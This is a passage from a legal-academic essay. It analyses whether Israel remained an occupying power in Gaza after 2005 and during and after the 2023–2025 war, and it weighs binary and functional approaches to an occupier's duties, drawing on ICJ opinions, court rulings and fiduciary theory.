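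The war supplies some of the evidence that Jaber and Bantekas said was missing. This time Israel did set out to destroy Hamas's ability to govern, yet two years later Hamas still ran part of Gaza. Israeli troops surrounded Gaza City within about a week of the ground invasion, so Israel could make its physical presence felt within a reasonable time. But the Court mentioned presence only as a means of enforcing authority, which Israel struggled to do.

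The war still does not prove that Israel lacked this ability in 2005. By the time of the war, Hamas had had sixteen years since its takeover to build tunnels and train fighters. In the autumn of 2005 a divided Palestinian Authority held Gaza, and the Israeli army might have retaken it in days. Ferraro's rule is that an area is not occupied if an army would need significant combat operations to recapture it. If the rule applies to an army that left by choice, Israel's control may have lapsed gradually as Hamas grew stronger, rather than on the day the last soldier left.

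Kumaran also criticises the Court for relying on Israel's power to close borders, restrict supplies and enforce a buffer zone, because besieging armies do the same. Syrian rebels surrounded the towns of Nubl and al-Zahraa for more than three years, and Serb forces kept Sarajevo short of food and largely cut off. Neither siege was an occupation of the people inside. He concedes that Israel had a tighter hold on Gaza than most besiegers do, but he regards Israel's control of the population registry and its collection of taxes as much better evidence of occupation.

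Kumaran is right about the evidence. A besieging army does not decide who is officially a resident of the city or collect its customs revenue. These are acts of government, and the Court mentioned the registry in paragraph 89 but left it out of the list in paragraph 93. His conclusion that these acts were enough to keep Gaza occupied is harder to accept, because he also argues that Israel could not enforce its authority there, and Article 42 requires authority that "can be exercised". The registry is better evidence that Israel kept one function of government than that it kept Gaza as a whole under its authority.

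### The Israeli Supreme Court's ruling of March 2025

During the war, Israel's Supreme Court considered Gaza's status again. In March 2024, Gisha and other organisations petitioned it to order the government to let in more humanitarian aid, arguing among other things that Israel was now an occupying power. On 27 March 2025 three judges, led by the Court's president, Isaac Amit, unanimously rejected the petition. They held that Israel did not have effective control of Gaza, even with its army inside, because it had not taken over government from Hamas. They concluded that Israel's duty to allow aid through therefore came from the ordinary law of war, and that the petitioners had not shown that Israel was failing to meet it.

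Whether Gaza was occupied greatly affected how far Israel could restrict aid. Outside an occupation, a party to a conflict may attach conditions to relief, for instance to stop the enemy from diverting it. An occupying power has far less choice when supplies run short. The ruling came in the middle of a complete blockade. Israel let no aid into Gaza between 2 March and 18 May 2025, according to the ICJ's opinion of October 2025.

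The judges had a respectable case for Gaza as a whole, since Hamas still policed much of the population when they ruled. But their reasoning was weak in treating Gaza as a single unit, as the International Court of Justice had also done in reaching the opposite result. By early 2025 the Israeli army had held the land along the Egyptian border for ten months. If the army could function there and no Palestinian authority could, that land was occupied, regardless of who controlled the rest of Gaza.

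### The October 2025 opinion

In October 2024 Israel's parliament passed two laws against UNRWA, which Israel accused of employing members of Hamas. The General Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice what obligations Israel had to UN agencies and to others bringing aid to the Palestinians. This time the Court could not leave the war out of its opinion, because most of the facts concerned Gaza since October 2023. It issued the opinion on 22 October 2025, twelve days after a ceasefire took effect.

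Just Security notes that the Court only had to repeat briefly that the West Bank and East Jerusalem were occupied. Gaza needed more explanation. In paragraph 85 the Court recalled its 2024 finding that Israel's obligations were commensurate with its control. In paragraph 86 it held that this control had since "increased significantly", and that Israel's obligations had grown with it. It also accepted that intense fighting could affect how an occupying power must carry out some of its duties. On this basis it applied the rules on food and relief to Israel as an occupying power in Gaza.

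In the Lieber Institute's *The ICJ Obligations of Israel Advisory Opinion*, Raphaël van Steenberghe, a professor of humanitarian law, points out that the Court called Israel an occupying power in Gaza without saying when or how a new occupation had begun. It seems to have assumed that the old one had never ended, either in 2005 or after 7 October 2023. If he is right, the Court has now answered the question that Iwasawa thought it had left open, but without giving further reasons.

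Judges criticised the passage for opposite reasons. Judge Juan Manuel Gómez Robledo complained that the Court had not declared Gaza fully occupied. His objection has some force, because the Court found a large increase in Israel's control but still tied its obligations to the degree of that control. In the United Nations' *Separate opinions and declarations* (2025), Judge Sebutinde agreed that Israel had to ensure adequate supplies, but she thought the situation was changing too quickly, and the evidence was too unreliable, for the Court to say that control had increased significantly.

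Van Steenberghe doubts that the whole of Gaza met the conditions for a new occupation. He considers whether the Court could have declared only part of it occupied, but thinks the moving front would have made the boundary hard to draw. That was a good reason for caution during the fighting, but a weaker one by the day of the opinion, because the ceasefire had drawn a line across Gaza. Israel quickly rejected the opinion, according to Prothom Alo's *UN court says Israel must ease aid into Gaza, provide ‘basic needs’* (2025).

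### Gaza since the ceasefire

Under the ceasefire of 10 October 2025, Israeli forces withdrew to what became known as the yellow line. They kept about 53 per cent of Gaza, including its entire border with Israel and Egypt. Hamas resumed policing the rest, where almost all of Gaza's roughly two million inhabitants lived. In December the Israeli chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, called the yellow line "a new border line".

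On 17 November 2025 the Security Council endorsed President Trump's peace plan in Resolution 2803, by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution provides for a Board of Peace to oversee Gaza's administration and reconstruction, and an international stabilisation force, both with mandates until the end of 2027. Israel is to withdraw in stages as Gaza is demilitarised, but it may keep troops along the perimeter until the threat of attack has gone. In January 2026 a committee of Palestinian technocrats under Ali Shaath, a former deputy minister, was formed to run daily affairs under the Board's supervision, and Hamas said it would hand the government over to the committee.

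None of those holding power describes itself as an occupier. Under the plan annexed to the resolution, Israel "will not occupy or annex Gaza", and Israel says its troops behind the yellow line are there to defend its border towns. The resolution describes the Board of Peace as a "transitional administration". Hamas calls the Israeli forces an occupation and rejected the resolution, saying it imposed an international guardianship on Gaza. The Palestinian Authority also regards Gaza as occupied, but it welcomed the resolution.

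By Ferraro's three conditions, the area that Israel held behind the yellow line was occupied. Israeli troops were stationed there, Hamas could not govern it, and Israel could. It makes little difference that few people were left, because the law also protects their property. Hamas's acceptance of the line was not consent to the troops' presence. The International Court of Justice held similarly in *Congo v. Uganda* that Congo had not consented to the presence of Ugandan troops by signing a ceasefire with a timetable for their withdrawal.

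On the other side of the line, the dispute about the years after 2005 continues with somewhat different facts. Israel still controlled what came in, and its troops were now much closer to the population, which strengthens the argument that it could enforce its authority, although the armed men Hamas still had in the streets weaken it. Transferring government to the technocrats would remove that obstacle, but it would also raise the question of whether a committee that owes its position to the Board of Peace can genuinely consent to foreign troops on behalf of Gaza's inhabitants.

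## Can the duties of occupation come in degrees?

Israel's position in Gaza after 2005 does not fit well with its owing either all the duties of an occupying power or none of them, although much of the argument assumes one or the other. The full set of duties would have required Israel to keep order in streets that Hamas policed. If Israel had no duties under occupation law, it could have controlled what entered Gaza while owing the inhabitants no more than any other enemy state would. The International Court of Justice took a position in between, calling Israel's obligations "commensurate" with its control. Lawyers had been debating such a position since about 2007 and still disagree about whether it is law.

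### All or nothing

On the binary approach, a state owes either all the duties of occupation in a place or none of them, depending on whether it is an occupying power there. Sean Watts, a law professor at the US Military Academy, writes for the Lieber Institute that this is the classical rule and that it did not allow for a "quasi-occupying power". A state that is not an occupying power still has other duties under the law of war, such as the duty not to attack civilians.

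On the functional approach, a state owes the duties of occupation that match the control or the functions of government it actually holds. It may owe some of them even if it holds too little to be an occupying power in the classical sense.

Partial occupation is a different idea and is compatible with the binary approach. The Geneva Conventions apply to "partial or total occupation", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that in a partly occupied country the duties apply only in the territory actually occupied. Suppose an army holds the northern half of a province and also controls the water supply of the southern half. Under the binary approach, it owes all the duties in the north and none in the south. Under the functional approach, it may also owe people in the south the duties that concern water.

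The International Court of Justice could have used "commensurate" in a geographical sense, to mean that Israel owed the full duties in whatever parts of Gaza it held. Watts thinks this would have fitted both the established law and the fragmented situation on the ground, but he concludes that the Court meant which duties applied, not where.

### From labels to consequences

Aeyal Gross, a law professor at Tel Aviv University, was probably the first to propose the functional approach for Gaza. In *Rethinking Occupation*, Gross (2012) recalls a 2006 conference in Glasgow where lawyers argued at length about whether Gaza and Iraq were still occupied. The discussion reminded him of a 1935 essay by the American legal philosopher Felix Cohen, who accused lawyers of "transcendental nonsense". Judges at the time asked whether a labour union was a "person" to decide whether anyone could sue it. Cohen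 thought they had this backwards, because calling a union a person only means that people can sue it. Whether they should be able to depends on consequences and values, which the word "person" does not settle.

Gross treats "occupation" the same way. He argues that a court should ask whether a state with a particular kind of control ought to have an occupier's duties in that respect, rather than first decide whether Gaza is occupied and then deduce Israel's duties. His main example is *Al-Bassiouni*, the 2008 case about Israel's cuts to Gaza's fuel and electricity. The case arose only because Israel was able to make the cuts, and Gross sees that power as itself the reason for a duty.

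Gross contrasts this reasoning with the Hostages Trial, where the judges said that an occupier's power is as great as its responsibility. In their view, an army that counts as an occupier is responsible for general order and therefore has all the powers it needs to keep it. Gross reverses the relationship and argues that an occupier's responsibility is as great as its power. He finds support in the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission's 2005 award on the western front. The Commission held that not all of an occupier's obligations could reasonably apply to Ethiopian troops who expected combat and stayed in an area for only a few days, although the troops still had to protect the civilians and property under their control.

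The two sentences state the same equation and differ only in which side a court settles first, but that order affects which powers a state can claim. Under the Hostages version, a state that qualifies as an occupant may claim powers it has not yet used, such as detaining people or requisitioning goods. Under Gross's version, a state that controls a border has duties there but no obvious claim to any further power.

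In *The Functional Approach as Lex Lata* (Verfassungsblog, 2024), Gross also uses his reasoning against some of Israel's critics. They had argued that Israel could not invoke self-defence after the attack of 7 October 2023, because a state may use only police methods in territory it occupies. Gross answers that Israel had no police function in Gaza between 2005 and 2023. In his view, these critics treat occupation as all or nothing, as do the lawyers who deny that Israel had any duties there.

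Gross does not discard the label of occupation entirely. When a reader asked whether a state that merely blockaded a territory it had never occupied would have the same duties, he replied that occupation still requires a foreign military that displaces the legitimate government or prevents it from functioning. A court must therefore decide whether a situation is an occupation before it considers particular functions. This brings back some of the argument he wanted to avoid, though much less depends on the answer. In Opinio Juris' *Writing ‘The Writing on the Wall’* (2017), he connects the approach with his view that occupation is a normative framework as well as a fact, so an occupant has duties as long as it keeps exercising power.

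### After withdrawal, during invasion and in between

Lawyers use the term "functional approach" for three separate claims, and a good argument for one may do nothing for the others.

**Some duties remain after withdrawal.** Ferraro proposes an exception to his three conditions when an army leaves but keeps important governmental powers without the local government's consent. Occupation law would then still apply "within the territorial and functional limits" of those powers. He notes that the treaties do not address unilateral withdrawal, probably because departing armies usually stop governing. But new technology and a shared border can now let an occupier control a territory from outside. If the law ignored this, an occupier could escape its duties by moving its troops across the border while keeping its powers.

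The ICRC endorsed this view in its new commentaries on the four Geneva Conventions, published between 2016 and 2025. According to Watts, the early volumes cite scholarship and the ICRC's own work in support of it, and the 2025 volume on the Fourth Convention also cites the 2024 advisory opinion. States often consult these commentaries but are not bound by them.

**Some duties begin during an invasion.** This claim goes back to the ICRC's first commentary on the Fourth Convention, published in 1958 with Jean Pictet as general editor. It says that, for the protection of individuals, "occupation" has a wider meaning in the Convention than in the Hague Regulations. On this reading, even a patrol that enters enemy territory without intending to stay may not take civilians away when it leaves. In *Naletilić*, the Yugoslavia tribunal took a similar view of individuals' rights.

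Three scholars debated the claim in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012. Marten Zwanenburg rejected it, because Article 42 of the Hague Regulations contains the only definition of occupation and an invader does not yet meet it. Marco Sassòli defended Pictet. Michael Bothe looked for a practical solution within Article 42, since invading troops may gain effective control of a small area very quickly.

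Robert Kolb, a law professor in Geneva, gives the best reason for Pictet's view in *Of Evolving Belligerent Occupation Law* (Articles of War, 2026). He calls it preposterous that an army could deport civilians while it was still advancing but not once it had firm control. Zwanenburg's textual point is sound, but it doesn't necessarily refute Pictet's view, because on Ferraro's reading the 1958 commentary lowers the threshold for certain rules without changing the definition of occupation.

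According to Just Security's *Closing Loopholes Across Time* (2026), the United States argued during its "war on terror" that the Convention protects civilians in enemy hands only in occupied territory or in the home territory of a party to the conflict. On that reading, an army could capture people during an invasion and move them to a third country, where they would have no protection under the Convention. The 2025 commentary finds no such geographical limit in the definition of protected persons and confirms that some rules of occupation apply during an invasion.

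Raphaël van Steenberghe, writing for the Lieber Institute, thinks the Court's 2025 opinion implies that the duties vary throughout an occupation, because the Court tied the extent of Israel's duties to its degree of control without treating the occupation as ever having ended. He calls this general use of the functional approach highly controversial.

It is also the riskiest claim for the inhabitants, because it could reduce the duties of an army that is still in place. The other two only add duties where none would exist under the binary approach. Kolb accepts only those two. He distinguishes "Hague occupation", in which troops control the territory and every duty applies, from "Geneva occupation", in which a state controls only certain activities and owes only the duties connected with them.

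### A crossing, a power line and the airspace

Suppose a state occupied a neighbouring enclave for thirty years and then withdrew all its soldiers. A local government now runs the police, courts, schools and hospitals. The state still controls the only crossing, supplies nearly all the electricity and patrols the airspace with drones, all without that government's consent. On the binary approach, the state probably owes no duties of occupation. The table lists what it would plausibly owe on the functional approach. Articles are from the Fourth Geneva Convention unless marked otherwise.

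| What the state controls | Duties that apply | Duties that do not |
|---|---|---|
| The crossing | Agree to relief when supplies are short, let it through and not divert it (Articles 59 and 60); not cause shortages of food and medicine (part of Article 55); let school supplies in (Article 50) | Distribute goods inside the enclave; keep order there; run the schools |
| The electricity supply | Keep it going as far as its means allow, above all for hospitals and water (Article 43 of the Hague Regulations; Articles 55 and 56) | Repair the local grid; manage the hospitals |
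| The airspace | Allow relief flights and the evacuation of patients by air where these are needed (Articles 56 and 59) | Police the streets; maintain courts and prisons |

The border crossing is the clearest case, and Kolb uses border control as his example of partial occupation. Duties there also matter most in practice, because only an occupying power must agree to relief whenever the population lacks supplies. Gross would not hold Israel accountable for the curriculum of a school that Hamas runs, but he would if Israel's border controls kept out the school's books.

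Electricity is more contentious. During the 2014 war in Gaza, some Israeli jurists argued in an opinion discussed in parliament that Israel could cut off water and electricity, because Gaza was not occupied and Israel therefore had no duty to provide for its people. Twelve Israeli international lawyers submitted an opposing opinion. One of them, Lieblich, explains the reasoning in *The Normative and Functional Approaches to Occupation* (2017). Gaza depended almost entirely on Israel for electricity, partly because Israel alone had controlled the territory for almost forty years. Controlling that supply is a function of government, so an occupier's positive duties apply to it.

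The second step is doubtful as a general rule. Many countries buy electricity from a neighbour, and the neighbour does not govern them by selling it. The enclave differs because it became dependent under foreign rule and because the same state holds the crossing through which it might import fuel or generators. The power line alone would be a weak basis for the duty, but it is a much stronger one when combined with the crossing and the thirty years of occupation, so a court cannot always examine one function at a time.

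Control of the airspace creates the fewest duties, since nobody can police streets from the air. But if the state used its drones to enforce a curfew, it would be regulating the inhabitants' daily lives and would have to respect the limits on how an occupier may do so, such as the ban on collective punishment.

### Choosing which duties to have

Watts warns that a state could use what he calls an "à la carte" regime to get rid of duties it finds burdensome. It might give up the functions that cost the most and keep those that serve its security.

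Gross expects this to happen, and he does not object if it gives the inhabitants more control over their own lives. But he argues, based on Article 43 of the Hague Regulations, that an occupier keeps a duty if nobody else is performing it, or if the occupier is preventing the legitimate government from performing it. The state in the example could leave the schools to the local government, but it could not escape its duties at the crossing by locking the gates and sending the guards home.

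The binary approach also lets states apply the law of occupation selectively. According to Lieblich's summary of Gross's 2017 book, Israel has relied on that law to issue security legislation in the West Bank, but has denied on formal grounds that the territory was occupied when the same law forbade it to move its own civilians there.

This is a fair answer to Watts, but the Court's 2024 wording omits Gross's limit. It ties the duties to authority that a departed power *continues* to exercise, so a state that neglected a function while preventing anyone else from taking it over could argue that it was no longer exercising that function. The exercise test in *Congo v. Uganda* has the same weakness on a larger scale. Courts would need to make Gross's limit part of the rule.

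One reader of Gross's essay, Gidon Shaviv, raised the opposite concern, that an occupied people might avoid taking over schools or power stations to keep the occupier responsible for them. That is possible, but most populations under foreign control have stronger reasons to govern themselves.

Watts also fears that the law would deter less if duties came in degrees. The full regime covers nearly every aspect of life, and a government that has to accept all of it may hesitate before it displaces another state's authority. It might be more willing to take partial control if doing so brought only some of those duties.

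The full set of duties can deter only a government that expects to be bound by them, and governments have often avoided them by denying that they were occupiers. Partial duties make such a denial less useful. They also preserve the deterrent for a state considering a conventional occupation, provided that an army in full control still owes every duty, as Kolb maintains. If the duties can vary throughout an occupation, even an army in full control may not owe all of them, and Watts's concern is justified.

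### The missing legal basis

Watts's most difficult question is what legally excuses an occupying power from some duties but not others. The Court said in 2025 that occupation law contains no freestanding security exception, and that any limit on Israel's obligations must rest on a specific rule. Watts considers whether the Court meant a derogation, a general defence such as necessity, or the kind of limitation that human rights law permits, but finds no clear answer in the opinion.

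Under the binary approach, a state that has withdrawn or is still invading owes no duties of occupation, so it needs no excuse for not performing them. The claim that it does owe some of them needs a legal basis. Ferraro bases it on the law's purpose, which is to prevent a gap in authority and protection. Interpreting a treaty by its purpose is reasonable, but it gives weaker support than treaty wording that states the duties.

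Watts's objection is strong when an army is still in control. The fact that many duties already adjust to circumstances partly answers it. Article 43 requires only what is possible, and Article 55 requires an occupying power to ensure food and medical supplies "to the fullest extent of the means available to it". An army under fire may therefore do less without breaching either rule, and explaining this requires no theory of degrees. Prohibitions such as the one on deportation contain no similar wording, and an army with little control can comply with them as easily as one with a great deal.

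The third paragraph of Article 6 of the Fourth Convention is the closest the treaties come to a graded regime. One year after the general close of military operations, most of the Convention ceases to apply in occupied territory, but the occupying power remains bound by a list of articles "to the extent that such Power exercises the functions of government". Some lawyers have read this as a new definition of when an occupation ends. Ferraro rejects that reading because the paragraph only regulates how much of the Convention applies while an occupation continues.

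He is right, but the paragraph shows that governments in 1949 were willing to let the duties of occupation shrink, and that they specified which ones would survive. Their list includes the duty to accept relief but not the duty to ensure food supplies. Judges who apply the functional approach have no such list. The precedent also became much weaker in 1977, when Protocol I dropped the one-year limit and made the rules apply until the occupation ends.

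Watts's last objection is that few states have endorsed the functional approach. The approach came mainly from scholars and humanitarian organisations, and he asks why the Court did not survey what governments do and what they believe the law requires. Gross replies that the approach is now law, since both the ICRC and the Court have adopted it. But the ICRC is not a state, and the Court's opinions are advisory. In September 2024 the Israeli government told its own Supreme Court that occupation law is "binary" and that the international Court's remarks on the subject were not binding.

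Many other governments called Gaza occupied after 2005, but this supports the view that the whole regime of occupation still applied, not that parts of it did. Oddly, some of the best official support for partial application comes from Israel's Supreme Court in *Al-Bassiouni*, which derived some of Israel's obligations from its control of the crossings. Gross considers the case wrongly decided but cites that passage as an early sign of the functional approach.

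### Is the label still needed?

If duties follow particular kinds of control, a court may not need to call anyone an occupying power. Van Steenberghe argues that, in its 2025 opinion, the Court could have relied on its earlier finding that some duties had continued in Gaza after 2005 and asked which of them now applied. He compares these with the duties, such as humane treatment, that a state still owes its remaining detainees after a war has ended.

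Because the Court classed Israel as an occupying power, it could apply human rights treaties to Gaza without examining who controlled which people or places during the fighting. The classification also supported its conclusion that Israel had to respect the United Nations' privileges and immunities there. Both conclusions depended on Israel's control of the territory. Van Steenberghe finds it inconsistent that the Court measured control by degrees for occupation law but treated it as a simple fact for the other rules.

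He suggests that the Court could have assessed every obligation according to Israel's actual control, though this would have required a separate analysis for Gaza. That approach would have been more consistent but considerably harder for anyone on the ground to apply. A commander who knows that a district is occupied can look up the duties in a manual, but one who knows only that the army has some control over it needs legal advice on each duty. Kolb sees this loss of certainty as the main disadvantage of partial occupation.

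### Does a full occupation have to come first?

The International Court of Justice has accepted partial duties only for a state that previously had full control and then withdrew. Oscar Pearce, an Australian lawyer, argues against this restriction in a 2025 article for the American Branch of the International Law Association. He imagines that a new Israeli government gave up every remaining power over Gaza in 2019 and that its successor took the same powers back in 2021. The people of Gaza would then live under the same controls as before the interruption, but on the Court's wording Israel would no longer have any duties, because the second period of partial control did not follow a full occupation.

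The second period might be seen as only the untidy end of the old occupation, so Pearce adds a case with no earlier occupation. A state defeats its neighbour's forces in a border region with remote attacks and never sends in its army. It imposes a curfew, enforces it with drones, and requisitions a hospital on the border for its own population. Article 57 of the Fourth Convention allows an occupying power to requisition civilian hospitals only temporarily and in urgent cases, for wounded soldiers. Pearce sees no good reason why the inhabitants should lose that protection because the state took less than full control.

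He proposes a two-part test. The full law of occupation would still apply to a state with effective control. A state without effective control would owe duties "commensurate" with its control if it could and did exercise key elements of authority in place of the local government.

Pearce's cases show the restriction can produce arbitrary results, but his wording covers too much, because the second part of the test requires neither an army nor a lack of consent. Swiss controllers manage air traffic over part of southern Germany by agreement, and nobody thinks Switzerland owes the residents an occupier's duties. Pearce says the test should cover only "exceptional public power", which presumably rules out such arrangements, but a workable rule would have to exclude them explicitly.

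Lieblich identified a harder problem in 2017. Suppose one state peacefully takes over another's natural resources through state-owned companies. It then controls something that governments normally control, without any war or previous occupation. If this is enough to create duties of occupation, the functional approach has little connection left with the law of war and becomes a version of human rights law applied abroad.

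Pearce welcomes the comparison with human rights law, where the same question arose earlier. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Filling in the Blanks* (2025), he describes two answers. Marko Milanovic would bar states from violating human rights anywhere, but require them to protect people from others' violations only in territory they control. Yuval Shany would apply human rights duties wherever a state's conduct has a direct, significant and foreseeable impact on individuals. Pearce favours a model like Shany's for occupation law.

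A complete merger of occupation law with human rights law would still lose two rules of occupation law. Human rights treaties contain no general rule that a foreign power must leave existing laws in place, and no express ban on moving its own civilians into the territory. Occupation law has these rules because an occupier governs land that belongs to others. That is a reason to keep the requirement of a hostile military, as Gross does, even if a court drops the requirement of an earlier full occupation.

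### Measuring "commensurate"

Pearce acknowledges that nobody has settled how to calculate a commensurate duty. The word "commensurate" suggests that a state with half the control owes half the duties, or owes each duty at half strength. Neither idea makes much sense for a rule such as the ban on deportation.

His solution is to avoid general statements about the level of control and ask about one duty at a time. If a state has withdrawn but requisitions a hospital, for example, the rule on requisitioning hospitals applies. He thinks the approach suits prohibitions best, since a state can usually comply with them by refraining from an act. For rules that concern a field of government, such as the courts, he would ask whether the state has kept that field to itself and excluded the local authorities. This largely replaces the functional approach's scale with a yes-or-no question for each duty.

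That makes the method usable, but it does not resolve cases of shared control. Whether people in an enclave have enough to eat may depend on the state that holds the crossing, a second neighbour with its own crossing, and the local authorities who distribute the food. Gross accepts that several parties can be responsible at once but gives no formula for dividing the responsibility. He also leaves open whether Israel should have intervened to restore order when Fatah and Hamas fought in Gaza in 2006 and 2007. If keeping order was not among the functions Israel still had there, it had no duty to act and perhaps no right to.

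Someone also has to decide which duties apply while people still depend on them. Gross reports that Valentina Azarov asked him in 2012 who that would be. A court can establish years later who controlled a crossing in a particular month, but until then the state that holds the crossing decides for itself what it owes. A partial remedy would be to extend the reversed burden of proof from the *Congo v. Uganda* reparations judgment. A state that controlled a single function would then have to show that its conduct of that function did not cause the inhabitants' losses. The International Court of Justice has not said whether a state with only partial control would bear that burden.

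## Why control might create duties

Lawyers disagree about how much control creates which duties, but most assume that control should create duties. Whether it should is a moral question that the treaties do not settle. People usually owe special duties because they agreed to them, did something wrong or took on a role, such as doctor. An occupying power may have agreed to nothing, may be fighting a lawful war and often denies having any role.

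### An argument in four premises

One moral argument for the occupation rule runs as follows:

1. The holder of power has displaced whoever protected the people there.
2. Those people cannot protect themselves.
3. The holder can protect them.
4. The holder's own account of its status is too self-serving to decide what it owes.

The conclusion is that the holder owes these people protection, whatever it claims to be. All four premises are true of a typical occupation, but each has exceptions.

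**Displacement.** In January 1979 Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge out of Phnom Penh. The Khmer Rouge had caused the deaths of well over a million Cambodians in less than four years, so Vietnam can hardly have displaced the people's protector. It would be strange if the Vietnamese army owed Cambodians less because their previous rulers had murdered so many of them. The relevant fact is that nobody else could now protect people in the places Vietnam held. The premise should be that the holder occupies the position a protector would need, whether or not it removed one.

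The political philosopher Robert Goodin gives a reason to accept this wider version in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?* (1988). He regards a state's special duties to its citizens as general duties that we assign to particular states because this works better than everyone looking after everyone. If the assigned state fails or disappears, the general duty remains, and somebody else has to take it over.

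People's inability to help themselves is a reason for an occupying power to provide for them. Article 55 of the Fourth Geneva Convention, for instance, requires it to bring in food if local resources are inadequate. But the duty not to harm people does not depend on whether they can look after themselves. In October 1943 Danes hid most of the country's Jews from the German occupiers and ferried more than 7,000 people to Sweden. Their success did not release Germany from any duty, least of all the duty not to deport anyone.

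**Ability.** A holder's inability to meet a duty is a good excuse only if the holder did not cause it. A month before the invasion of Iraq, General Eric Shinseki, the US Army's chief of staff, told a Senate committee that controlling the country afterwards would take several hundred thousand soldiers. The coalition sent far fewer. If its troops could not police Baghdad, that was largely because of its own planning.

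An occupier's account of its position can be self-serving. *Preoccupied with occupation* (Arai-Takahashi, 2012) reports that many occupying powers and many scholars have tried to rationalise exceptions to the rule against changing an occupied country's laws. Some holders understate their control, but invaders before 1874 gained by exaggerating how much they occupied. The ousted government's account may be self-serving too. No party's description should therefore settle whether territory is occupied, although an admission against a government's own interests is good evidence.

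This premise concerns only who decides. A holder can be sincere and even correct about its title, as Eritrea was about Badme, and still owe the duties. The other three premises are facts about the holder's position, and they create a duty only if some moral principle connects them to one.

### Four possible grounds

**The dependants' vulnerability.** Goodin, in *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), argues that our responsibilities extend well beyond the people we have made promises to. According to *The Vulnerability Principle*, a blog post on the book, he holds that we acquire special responsibilities to others to the extent that they are "specially vulnerable or in some way dependent" on our choices. Another post, *Parental Responsibility*, reports that he finds it implausible to model parents' duties on contracts. A father who never planned to have a child must still feed it. By the same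 reasoning, a holder owes the same duties whether or not it promised anything.

Vulnerability may seem to give duties to too many parties, since a hungry population also depends on every rich country with spare grain. Goodin answers that the duty falls on those who are specially able to help, and an army that controls the roads and the port is much better placed to help than a distant government.

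Courts do not accept that vulnerability alone creates a fiduciary duty, which is a duty to use discretionary power for another's benefit. In *Galambos v. Perez* (2009), a bookkeeper put about $200,000 of her own money into the failing law firm where she worked, lost it, and sued her employer. The Supreme Court of Canada held that he owed her no fiduciary duty over the money, because he had no discretionary power over her interests in the matter and had not undertaken to look after them. An occupying power has discretionary power over the inhabitants, but it may not have undertaken to look after their interests.

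Vulnerability also explains some duties of occupation better than others. It is an obvious reason to supply food and medicine but a weaker reason to leave existing laws in place, since a well-meaning occupier might protect people better by replacing bad laws.

**The wrong of displacement.** An army that removes a government must do that government's essential work until the government returns. In the same way, someone who takes down a stair rail to move a piano must guard the stairs until the rail is back, even if the family never asked for a promise. This explains why the duty falls on the army rather than on a rich bystander, and why the army must act as a caretaker rather than remake the country.

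Wrongful displacement is too narrow a ground for an occupant's duties, which do not depend on wrongdoing. Ukraine arguably did no wrong when it displaced the Russian authorities in Sudzha, but that would not exempt it from those duties. In an example from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, a hiker caught in a blizzard breaks into an empty cabin and burns the furniture to stay alive. The hiker is right to do so but should still compensate the owner. People can owe something for damage they were justified in causing, so the ground should be displacement itself, wrongful or not. Even this broader ground does not cover Vietnam in Cambodia, or an army that takes over a district from an earlier occupier.

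**The fiduciary theory of public power.** In *The Fiduciary Constitution of Human Rights*, Fox-Decent and Criddle (2009) argue that a state is a fiduciary for everyone subject to its power, including foreigners. They argue that it owes these people equal security under the rule of law because it has assumed powers they cannot resist. The argument draws on Kant's idea that nobody may use people as mere instruments or rule them at will. The theory also covers "statelike actors", which could include an army governing foreign territory. William & Mary Law School's *Fiduciaries of Humanity*, a summary of the two scholars' later book, describes states as trustees for both their own nationals and foreigners under their jurisdiction.

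On this theory, a holder owes duties because it has taken power, whether or not it has promised anything. The theory explains well why an occupying power may not force inhabitants into work connected with military operations, since that treats them as tools. It also explains why lawful and unlawful occupants owe the same duties.

The argument depends heavily on what it means to assume power. A bank robber with a gun has irresistible power over the customers, but it would be odd to call him their fiduciary. His duty is to let them go. Fox-Decent and Criddle require an *institutional* assumption of sovereign powers, which would exclude the robber because he does not claim to govern anyone. But an army that refuses to govern could then use the same excuse. The best reply is that an army has taken the powers of government if it prevents anyone else from using them. That seems right, but the duty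 then comes from excluding other protectors, much as in the wider version of the first premise.

James Edelman, then a judge in Western Australia, argues in *The Role of Status in the Law of Obligations* (2013) that a fiduciary duty arises only if a person has undertaken it. He thinks that holding an office does not create the duty, though it helps to show what the holder undertook. An undertaking can be implicit in conduct, and the test is how a reasonable observer would understand that conduct, not what the person privately intended.

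Paul Miller, another theorist of fiduciary law, starts from discretionary power over another person's important interests. He uses "power" to mean authority, which somebody has to grant, accept or decree, so influence over a person is not enough, however strong. He allows that the law can occasionally impose the fiduciary role on someone who never accepted it, such as an unwilling parent.

If duties come from undertakings, a holder that promised nothing owes the least. An army that put up posters disclaiming all responsibility would owe less than one whose posters promised to restore order, unless its conduct showed that it had undertaken something anyway. Its callousness would reduce its duties. Defenders of the undertaking view could reply that governments made their promise in advance, because every state has now joined the Geneva Conventions and so has agreed to perform an occupant's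 duties if it ever becomes one. This is a good reply for states today, but they made that promise to one another, not to the inhabitants, and Eritrea had not yet made it when it seized Badme.

The view is also controversial within private law. In *Fiduciary duties and voluntary undertakings*, Conaglen rejects Edelman's account and argues that another theory explains the same rules better. In *Fiduciary Obligations*, Gallanis (2011) praises an earlier article by Edelman but regrets that it did not discuss constructive trusts, which courts impose without any undertaking.

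These grounds are compatible. Vulnerability best explains why an occupying power must provide for people, and displacement best explains why it must preserve what it found. A promise can add to those duties, but it is a poor basis for them because a holder could then avoid them by promising nothing.

### Duties without appointment in private law

English courts have long imposed an office-holder's duties on people whom nobody appointed. A *trustee de son tort* (law French for "of his own wrong") is someone who starts administering trust property as if he were its trustee. The leading case is *Soar v Ashwell* (1893), which the UK Supreme Court recounted in *Williams v Central Bank of Nigeria* (2014). The trustees of a family fund had handed it to their solicitor, Ashwell, who ran it for them and misapplied the money. Trustees, unlike most wrongdoers, could not defeat an old claim by pointing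 to the time that had passed. The Court of Appeal applied the same rule to Ashwell, although nobody had appointed him trustee. One of the three judges called him a trustee de son tort, while the others relied on his position as the trustees' solicitor.

In *Williams*, Lord Sumption explained that the term "constructive trustee" covers two kinds of people. The first, like Ashwell, purports to act for the beneficiaries and is a trustee from the moment he takes charge. The second takes the property for himself or helps another to steal it. He never becomes a trustee, and a court can make him pay as if he were one only because he has already done wrong.

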